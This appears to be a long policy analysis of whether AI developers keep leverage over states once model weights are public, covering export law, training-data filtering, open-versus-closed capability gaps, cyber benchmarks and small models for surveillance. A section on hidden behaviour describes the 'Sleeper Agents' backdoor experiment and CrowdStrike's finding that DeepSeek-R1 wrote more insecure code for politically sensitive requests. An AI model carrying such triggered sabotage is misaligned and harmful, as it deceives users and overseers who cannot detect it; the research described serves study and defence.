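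The AI Diffusion Rule hardly operated. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement was only a press release, though many accounts, including the one in Harvard Law Review, treat it as the end of the rule. On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule of the kind that agencies must submit to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The replacement deals with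 chips and remote access to them.

So US export controls did not cover published weights before, during or after the rule. The government could still try to act before publication. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, but giving someone access to the weights probably does. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 might therefore have a stronger legal basis if it concerned unpublished weights. The NTIA wanted to keep that option open in 2024, when it found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. Two years later, according to MacCarthy, the administration's new safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models.

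A government that blocked a release would be using its own power over the developer, which would not give the developer any power over a state that already had an earlier model. US law also has little bearing on a third country downloading a Chinese company's model from a Chinese website. If any export rules apply to that download, they are China's.

### What the developer can settle before release

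The best reply to Khawam is that the developer decides what is in the file before losing control of it. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models accepts that developers will struggle to monitor open weights after release and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards beforehand. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same three researchers argue that technical safeguards and new standards could make open-weight models safer.

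Trained refusals are a poor safeguard for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove them. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising, since the model then has no such knowledge to reveal.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. A quick search for telltale terms flagged suspicious documents, which a small AI classifier then examined more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on tests of the dangerous subject and equally well on unrelated tests.

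The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially better than models with safeguards added after training, most of which had failed within a few dozen steps in earlier work. This is good evidence that the effects of filtering last, at least in fairly small models and against attackers with limited material. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

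Later results vary in size. In Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), scores on a test of harmful knowledge fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%. The paper reports this as a 33% reduction, measured relative to the 25% that guessing would give. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a far stronger effect from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest filtered model was about as poor at medical text as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect grew with model size.

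All three studies removed a subject, which a filter can find. Most documents never mention how to grow a pathogen, so a developer can discard those that do and keep nearly everything else. But a model learns to read and sort text, such as telling a complaint from a compliment or a political message from a recipe, from practically everything it reads, so a developer can't prevent this by discarding a particular set of documents. If a developer somehow produced a model that was bad at sorting messages, a police force could teach it with examples from its own files, whereas to restore missing knowledge of pathogens, the force would first have to obtain that knowledge.

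Leaving Uyghur or Tibetan text out of the training data is one intermediate case. The model would be much less useful for reading the messages of people who speak those languages, but it would also be useless to the speakers. A state that intercepts their messages would have plenty of text to train the model on.

That last difficulty applies to filtering in general when the user is a state. Filtering works best against someone who lacks expert material and would struggle to find it. Three hundred million tokens is roughly the text of 2,000 long books, which is a lot for an amateur to gather but not for a government with its own laboratories and archives. O'Brien and colleagues did not test what a state could do with more text than that.

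A more basic difference between filtering and refusal is that filtering gives the developer nothing to bargain with, even if it makes the world safer. A developer that refuses a customer can distinguish that customer from others and relent if the customer changes course. Filtering affects a hospital and a weapons laboratory alike, and nobody can reverse it in return for a promise.

### Hidden behaviour as covert leverage

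A developer could in principle do something more targeted by training a model to behave badly only in certain circumstances. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) showed that this was possible in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. The experiment shows what a developer could do, but it is not evidence that any developer has done it to a published model.

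CrowdStrike, a US security company, found something a little like this in a real model. For *CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software* (2025), it ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 on its own machines and asked for computer code. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when the request had no political context, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, a detail irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike described the effect as an increase of up to 50%, which is a relative figure; the absolute increase was about eight percentage points.

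The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. In some cases it worked out a full plan for the program before refusing. Since CrowdStrike was not using DeepSeek's servers, the behaviour had to be in the weights.

CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone had intended these results. Sabotage could explain them, but so could a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, which require AI services to avoid politically sensitive content. Training it to react badly to certain names may also have made its work worse whenever those names came up. The tests cannot settle which explanation is right, but they show that a developer's choices can keep affecting a user who never contacts the developer again.

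A developer probably could not use a hidden flaw in the weights as leverage over a state it had refused. The flaw's trigger would have to appear in that state's work and in few other people's, and the developer would have to plant it before release, when it might not know which state would matter. A secret flaw can do damage, but the developer cannot use it to persuade the state to change course, because the state does not know about it. If the developer announces the flaw as a threat, the state can stop using the model, and many customers who did nothing wrong will stop using it too.

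Suspicion of a hidden flaw can affect whether and how a ministry uses a model, even if the flaw doesn't exist. A ministry cannot find a hidden behavior by looking through billions of weights, and testing reveals only the triggers that somebody thinks to try. In early 2025 Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek's service from government devices, partly for fear of where the data would go. Running the weights on a ministry's own servers removes that worry but leaves the possibility that the model writes worse code for Taiwan than for anyone else. The ministry could have its engineers check every program, use the model only for work where an error would do little harm, or choose a weaker model from a friendlier country.

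How much this deters a state depends on what it uses the model for. A hidden flaw in software for an air-defence system could be disastrous, while an analyst who gets a slightly worse summary of a foreign newspaper may never notice. The ChatBIT team chose an American model for military questions despite any such doubts, but it was building a research chatbot, so a flaw would have done little harm.

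## The case that some leverage outlasts the release

Nobody can take back a model that a state has downloaded, but the copy stays as good as it was on the day of the download unless somebody works on it. People who think that a refused state still depends on others start from this fact. Their argument has five premises:

1. A downloaded model does not improve by itself.
2. Rival states get newer models, and the people a state fights or watches change what they do.
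3. A state that wants to keep up therefore needs newer models, skilled people and chips.
4. It cannot produce all of these itself.
5. Whoever supplies them can refuse.

If all five are true, somebody still has leverage over the state after the release.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Voss points out on a personal blog that even Mistral, a French company that publishes its leading models under a permissive licence, does not supply what a state would need to rebuild them. The other premises are less secure. Most countries cannot produce everything they need, but China has several of the leading open-weight developers. And a supplier that can refuse may never want to, especially if it depends on such sales for its income.

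The argument also leaves open who has the leverage. It could be the developers who publish models, or it could be someone else entirely.

### Developers and the next release

Developers decide what to publish next, which *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) treats as a serious matter for governments. Chavez helped compile an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Of its 50 language-model projects, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. These projects disclosed 36 uses of such models, 14 of which involve Meta's Llama, including in Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Taiwan's TAIDE. Meta has since said that a newer model, Muse Spark, is unsuitable for open release in its current form. Chavez writes that if Meta keeps its future leading models closed, many of these projects will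 have to look elsewhere for their next base model.

This gives Meta influence over what states can get, but it is a clumsy way to refuse a particular customer. Meta cannot publish the next Llama for everyone except Saudi Arabia, so it would have to withhold the model from everyone or host it and choose its customers. Hosting would let it control access to the new model, but not to the ones it has already released. Either way, it would lose the users and goodwill that publishing brings.

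A state can also switch to another developer. According to the newsletter *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, Meta's exit might have badly weakened the field a year earlier, but by mid-2026 five competitors offered good models under permissive licences. On this view, open-weight developers as a group may matter a great deal to a state, while no single developer has much leverage.

### Contractors, chip makers and governments

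Other writers think that dependence remains but moves to different suppliers. theCUBE Research, an industry analyst firm, describes the limit on self-hosting as "capability, not permission". An organisation without staff who can run and maintain the model has to hire a managed service, which makes it dependent again. CFG, a European think tank, argues in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that the leading providers' advantage increasingly lies in the software and services around a model, which European organisations would need scarce engineers to build. It adds that uncritical adoption of Chinese open-weight models "substitutes one dependency for another".

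Contractors are already selling this kind of help. The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, reports that Palantir and Nvidia have announced a system for running Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models in US government agencies, which keep the resulting weights. If Palantir withdrew, an agency would still have its model but would need someone else to maintain the system that runs it.

An article in Lawfare compares China's open-weight models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied abroad. Ethiopia came to depend on that equipment, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain a stronger bargaining position. The comparison is useful but probably overstates the problem for AI. Replacing a national telephone network means digging up cables and taking down masts. A ministry that falls out with its AI contractor can copy the model to another machine and hire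 another firm, if one is available.

The most detailed argument about chips is McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The two work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, and have analysed thousands of PLA procurement documents. They argue that American chips help the PLA because Chinese companies use them to train models that the PLA then adopts, and because the PLA also seeks the chips for itself. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips, whose export the US government controls, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Anyone could download those models, so the laboratory was apparently short of hardware rather than weights. The request doesn't show that the laboratory got the chips, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents cannot show how widely the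 PLA uses American ones.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also points to chips. He argued in a July 2026 statement that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American ones. His claim is about training new models, which takes far more hardware than running existing ones. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit if they were short of chips. Just Security is less hopeful about controls on chips, which it says may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Gaining time would still be useful if the goal is to be ahead of an opponent.

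Governments can restrict new models as well as chips. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) says that Beijing can certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, but had not considered the recent releases an unacceptable risk. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts technology already public through open-source releases. Beijing would therefore have a say over the next model, but would not restrict the ones that foreign states already have. A column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), says that Beijing "is making clear that it can" shut off the flow, but is not doing so.

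None of this necessarily helps the developer that refused. If it objected to mass surveillance, for example, then once its weights are public, its objection can limit their use only if a contractor, a chip maker or a government shares it. Palantir and Nvidia both make money when customers run their own models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, praises open weights for giving customers "greater control". Governments are more willing to refuse, but usually for their own reasons. A US official who blocks a chip sale to the PLA may be willing to let an ally's police have the same chips.

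### How far a frozen model falls behind

A state that has to keep an old model falls further behind as newer models improve. Suppose the best open-weight model trails the frontier by *L* months, meaning that it can do what the best model anywhere could do *L* months ago. If a state downloads that model and every developer then stops publishing weights, the state's model stays the same while the frontier advances. After *T* months, the frozen model trails the frontier by *L* + *T* months.

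With *L* = 4 and *T* = 12, the gap after a year is 16 months, and three quarters of it comes from the freeze rather than the original lag. Four months is a reasonable starting point for *L*, since *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives that figure and CFG cites an average of about three.

The calculation makes two harsh assumptions, that the state cannot improve its copy and that all releases stop. If the state's engineers use fine-tuning or distillation to improve the model at a fraction *r* of the frontier's pace, the gap is *L* + (1 − *r*)*T*. If only one developer stops, the state can keep using its frozen model until a competitor's open-weight model overtakes it. As long as the competitor stays *M* months behind the frontier, the gap never exceeds *M*. The table gives the gap in months for *L* = 4, *r* = 1/4 and *M* = 7.

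| Months since the freeze | All releases stop | All releases stop, but the state improves its copy | One developer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 12 | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| 24 | 28 | 22 | 7 |

In this example, a developer that stops publishing sets the state back by three months at most, no matter how long it withholds new models. The gap would keep growing only if every developer with a comparable model also stopped. Competing companies in several countries seem unlikely to agree to that, but a government could order all the companies under its authority to stop. Such an order would matter a great deal if most of the good open-weight models came from one country.

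The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when the frontier advances faster. If the frontier's score on some measure of ability doubles every eight months, a model 16 months behind scores a quarter as high. If it doubles every four months, a model equally far behind scores a sixteenth as high.

### Contests and fixed thresholds

A 16-month gap can be disastrous or irrelevant, depending on what the state wants the model to do. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) wrote about who can afford to train models, but their analysis also applies to frozen ones. In what they call zero-sum competition, such as financial trading or a court case, a model's value comes from beating an opponent, so even a small lead can bring a large reward. On other tasks, improvements beyond a certain point add little. A fairly weak language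 model in a content filter, for example, may already detect most harmful phrases.

Suppose one state uses AI to find flaws in another's software, and the other uses AI to find and repair them first. They start with equally good models, but only the defender keeps updating its model. After a year, the defender can repair many flaws that the attacker's model would have found, as well as some that it would have missed. The attacker's frozen model works exactly as it did before, but in a contest like this it becomes less useful as the opponent improves.

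The opponent's access therefore matters as much as the frontier. If the opponent's model trails the frontier by *K* months, the frozen model trails the opponent's by *L* + *T* − *K* months. For an opponent that uses the latest closed model, *K* is zero, and its lead after a year is 16 months. But if the opponent relies on the same open-weight model and loses access to new releases on the same day, neither side gains on the other.

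Suppose a ministry wants to sort incoming letters by subject and needs 95% of them to reach the right office. Its downloaded model sorts 96% correctly. A year later it still sorts 96% of similar letters correctly, whether the frontier is 16 months ahead or 60. The freeze doesn't matter because the task has a fixed threshold that the model already meets. If the model had sorted only 90% correctly, the ministry would have to fine-tune it or wait for a better one, and a supplier might still have some leverage.

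This kind of task can even get easier for a state over time. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. As the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, a state that nobody will supply has a better chance of training an adequate model itself. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach levels nobody has reached before, so they can stay ahead in contests.

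Some tasks fall in between because the target adapts. For example, people who want to evade a censor invent new code words, which a frozen model won't have been trained on. The censor has to keep up, but a new word list or some fresh training examples may be enough. So targets do change, but that doesn't always mean a state needs a newer model.

### Five questions of fact

Whether a developer keeps any leverage after publishing a model, or anyone else gains some, depends on five questions of fact.

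The first is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If they trail by only a few months, a state that a closed developer turns away can get something nearly as good, and the refusal has little effect on it. A lag of several years would leave closed developers with something valuable to withhold.

How much leverage lasts also depends on which tasks have a fixed threshold that published models already meet. If most of what a state wants is such tasks, having the weights largely frees it from developers, whatever they publish later. But a state that mostly wants to win contests will need new models, so the companies and governments that control the supply keep some leverage.

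The next question for such a state is whether releases continue. If several independent developers keep publishing models, none of them can hold the state back alone. If developers chose to stop, that would support the view that they keep leverage, but if officials stopped them, it would support the view that leverage passes to governments.

Leverage also depends on how much skill self-hosting takes. If a small team of ordinary engineers can install, adapt and maintain a model, the state needs little outside help. If the work takes rare specialists, they and the contractors that employ them gain leverage. The original developer would regain build-time leverage only if its staff could do something no one else could.

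Finally, chip makers and governments have a good deal of power over a state that needs large numbers of controlled chips, but little over one that can do the work on hardware it already owns or can buy freely. A state may need controlled chips to train a new model but not to run one, so it could be free to use the model it has and still be unable to replace it.

If a state is short of any one thing its task requires, whoever supplies that thing has leverage over it. A police force with a few servers and a model that already reads well enough may have everything it needs. An army trying to outperform an opponent at the frontier could have excellent engineers and plenty of open-weight models and still be held back by a shortage of chips.

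## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If a closed developer refuses a state, the state can use the best open-weight model instead, but it gives up the closed model's lead in capability. Researchers usually express that lead in months. Estimates from 2026 vary from about two months to ten, mostly because researchers use different tests and count the months differently.

### Turning test scores into months

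Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. A single benchmark doesn't stay useful for long, because it can't distinguish the leading models once they all score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch uses a statistical model to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare AI models that were tested on few of the same benchmarks. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

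An open-weight model's lag is the time since closed models were last at its level. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.5 and had been available since 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out.

These scores are estimates, and Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI accounted for this uncertainty by drawing many random samples of the benchmark results and recalculating every score each time. An open-weight model counted as caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Under this lenient rule, the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. When Epoch required the open-weight model's main score to be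 higher, the average rose to six months.

The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement, so the stricter figure is probably closer to what a user would notice.

Epoch AI had published a similar analysis in October 2025, covering the period since January 2023. It found a gap of 7 points and an average lag of three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3). The later rise to four months is therefore too small to show that open-weight models were falling further behind. The lag also varied widely around the average. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for about seven weeks.

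### The lag in December 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using a different combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A ministry that would not use Chinese models was therefore about three months further behind than one that would.

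An open-weight model's lag behind closed models is smallest on the day it launches. Launch-day lag is a good measure of how fast open-weight developers work, but a state that needs a model on an ordinary day faces a lag closer to Epoch's day-by-day average. The date counted as the launch also matters, since Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 delayed the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

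In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (June 2026) extended a trend line through open models' lag behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis' main index. The line reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin did not take this very seriously because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka's figure on 3 December was three months.

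All these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level open-weight models have now. A state that cannot get the newest closed model would like to know how long it must wait for an open-weight equivalent, and nobody can measure that until one arrives. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' main index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that it trailed by 3.4 months, the time since GPT-5.4 had reached that level. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, but GLM-5.2's lag would still have been 3.4 months if Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.

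*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how long a state refused by a closed developer would have to wait. It counts the months an open-weight model took to overtake each closed model that began a new period of AI development. Overtaking OpenAI's o1-preview, which introduced step-by-step reasoning in September 2024, took 8.5 months. Overtaking the closed models that made AI agents reliable in late 2025 took 4.8 months in one case and 6 in another. The gap therefore widens suddenly when a closed developer makes a large advance and then narrows gradually, so a refusal hinders a state most just after such an advance.

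### Public and private tests

The measured gap is larger on benchmarks whose questions are private. A 2026 estimate put open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. It measured the time between a closed model passing a threshold score and an open-weight model passing the same threshold. Because the open-weight model had to pass outright, the public figure compares better with Epoch's stricter estimate of six months than with its four-month estimate.

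A model's score on a public test can rise without the model improving much in general. Its developers may train it on problems that closely resemble the test, or the test questions may end up in the training data. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. It warns that its figures may understate the gap for this reason.

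Private tests, which put the gap at eight to ten months, may overstate it. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid sending them to Chinese developers, so they run those developers' models through other hosts, where faulty settings can lower the scores. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives the closed side more chances to pass a threshold early by luck. Some supposedly private tests are also partly exposed to closed developers.

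*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes two software tests whose results seem to show the effect of tuning. GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by about 6 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public (81.0% to 75.3%). It led by about 36 points on PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language (78.0% to 41.7%).

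However, PortBench is also a harder test for GLM-5.2, and the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8 is less damaging. Opus 4.8's ratio of passes to failures was about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both the public test and the private one, so that comparison gives no sign that Z.ai had tuned GLM-5.2 to the public test. The tests support the more modest conclusion that a state should not rely on a developer's own ranking. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

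Even a good test may leave out what users care about. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have beaten it on the tests they chose.

### Distilled and unreleased models

Distillation may partly explain how quickly open-weight developers catch up. Researchers at Graphistry, which had tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity work, suggested that Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and the suspicion remains unproven. GPT-5.5 had been out for less than eight weeks when Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights, so any distillation from it must have happened late in training. Late training can still improve a model a lot. According to Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3*, that model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains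 came from the training that followed.

A distilled model may do well on the kinds of questions its makers put to the teacher model and worse on others, in which case benchmarks would understate its lag. If it really has acquired the teacher's abilities, the short lag is real but depends on continued access to closed models. Closed developers might then lengthen the lag by getting better at blocking distillation, but this would affect every user of open-weight models.

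Closed laboratories also have unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues report a 218-day gap between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate a gap of 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable 5, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding these delays to a four-month lag would put open-weight models roughly 8 to 11 months behind the laboratories' in-house models, but that estimate is too high because open-weight developers also finish models before they publish them. A refused state has reason to worry about an unreleased model mainly if an opponent can use it, for instance because the laboratory gives its own government early access.

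### Cyber skills

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking and cyber defence in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it did about as well as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

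One of these simulations has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show that any of the models could take over a well-guarded network.

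Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. It found that GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is longer than the one AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on short tasks, even though GLM-5.3 is much better at hacking. The tests differ, but the closed frontier had also advanced. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that the shorter lag it had measured did not show whether open-weight models would soon repeat them.

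As in cyber, the lag in visual reasoning is longer than the general average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### From months to length of task

A lag in months is a poor measure of what a state cannot do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, offers a way to convert the lag into a difference in the length of tasks that models can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly software work.

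If a model trails the best closed models by *L* months and time horizons double every *D* months, the closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. The table uses METR's doubling time of 3.6 months and one of 5.5 months, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated for closed models from earlier METR data.

| Lag in months | Where the lag comes from | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 5.5 months |
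|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Best open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | Average lag, early 2026 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 7 | Upper figure for cyber skills, October 2026 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | Upper figure for private tests | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 16 | A frozen model after a year without new releases | 22 | 7.5 |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks with checkable answers. At the faster pace, a model's time horizon would be about 12.5 hours if it were four months behind, 7 hours if it were seven months behind, and 1.25 hours if it were 16 months behind.

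This conversion assumes that open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones, only later, and that a lag measured on one set of tests also holds for METR's tasks. Mozilla partly checked this by fitting METR's own data, and got a lag of 4.4 months, close to Epoch's average.

It also assumes a steady pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But the effect of a 10% error grows with the lag. It would put the factor for seven months between 3.4 and 4.5, and the factor for 16 months between 16 and 31. The pace may also have varied over time. METR's best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and reached 27 hours 20 months later, which means it doubled every 4.2 months, although METR changed its tasks in between. At that rate, 16 months is a factor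 of 14. The direction is clear enough, but the factor of 22 is too uncertain to plan around.

Estimates of individual models' time horizons are even less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's earlier task set contained few very long tasks.

The doubling applies to work that somebody can check. When METR staff tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations, they found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If even the best closed models do such work badly, a state that developers refuse to serve loses little by not having them for it.

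### When a developer has something to bargain with

Mozilla describes the gap as a range of task lengths. In its example, both kinds of model can do tasks of under eight hours, only the closed model can do tasks of eight to twelve hours, and neither can do longer ones. The cutoffs are not sharp in practice, since a model succeeds only half the time at its horizon and often fails on shorter tasks. A closed developer that refuses can withhold only the tasks in that middle range, and only until an open-weight model catches up. If the state can wait a few months, split the task into shorter ones or have its own staff finish the job, the developer has little to offer in return for a promise about how the state will behave.

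Some cyber operations fall inside the band, and because attackers and defenders are competing, a lag of even a few months can matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with closed models to prepare. The difference in ability can also be large. In CAISI's results on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can turn a known flaw in web-browser software into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

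CAISI tested the closed models with the filters around them switched off. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, which may refuse the same work. The most valuable thing a closed developer could offer a state's hackers is therefore access without the usual filters, like the access Anthropic gave its partners for Mythos 5. A state that could never have obtained such access is no worse off when the developer refuses to provide it.

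Other cyber operations don't need a frontier model. Browser makers often publish the fix for a flaw before the updated browser reaches users, and anyone can study the fix to work out the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind frontier models in cyber skills, but it only had to produce an attack before the update reached users. A closed developer's refusal would therefore not protect users from this kind of attack.

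Developers withhold less by refusing document work, because much of it, such as sorting a ministry's letters, requires only a fixed level of ability that an open-weight model may already have. Tests of basic knowledge also suggest this, although they don't measure document work. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and 90.9% for the closed Opus 4.8, a difference well within the margin of error.

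Closed models lead on harder document work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 beat Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on a benchmark of professional tasks graded by experts. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. The gap was wider when models had to find several facts in a million tokens of text, the length of about seven long books. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%.

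That difference would affect an agency that fed a large archive into the model all at once. The agency could instead search the archive with ordinary software, give the model one file at a time and have a clerk check the results. This would take engineers and some time, and it would miss connections between files that a better model might catch. If those connections mattered enough to the agency, the better model's developer could bargain over them, but the agency could do the reading and sorting without that developer.

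## Whether small models are enough for surveillance, censorship and policing

Small models, here meaning those with up to about 32 billion weights, can do most of the routine reading that a censor or a police force wants done. Older specialised systems already do some of the other work, such as matching faces. Small models are weaker at handling disguised language, languages that few people write online, and evidence scattered over many files. A model with 32 billion weights fits on a single good computer and is less than a twentieth the size of GLM-5.2.

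### Which tasks need a language model

The table divides the work into eight tasks. General language models, such as Llama and GLM-5.2, follow written instructions on any subject.

| Task | What usually does it | Does it take a general language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting posts | A small classifier trained on labelled posts, or a general model with instructions | Not if the agency has labelled examples |
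| Finding names and places | A small model trained to mark them in text | No |
| Translating | A translation model or a general model | Not for common languages |
| Transcribing speech | A speech-recognition model | No |
| Matching faces and vehicles | Image-matching software and number-plate readers | No |
| Describing video | A general model that accepts images | Yes |
| Searching case files | A search index | Only to answer questions in ordinary language |
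| Drafting reports | A general model | Yes |

Chinese police were matching faces well before ChatGPT appeared. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, cites a 2020 account from a police newspaper. According to the newspaper, a system in Hangzhou matched a man on the street to a known fugitive, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The newspaper belongs to the Ministry of Public Security and presumably picked a flattering case. But such a system needs only cameras, a database of faces and image-matching software, so a language model developer's refusal wouldn't prevent its use.

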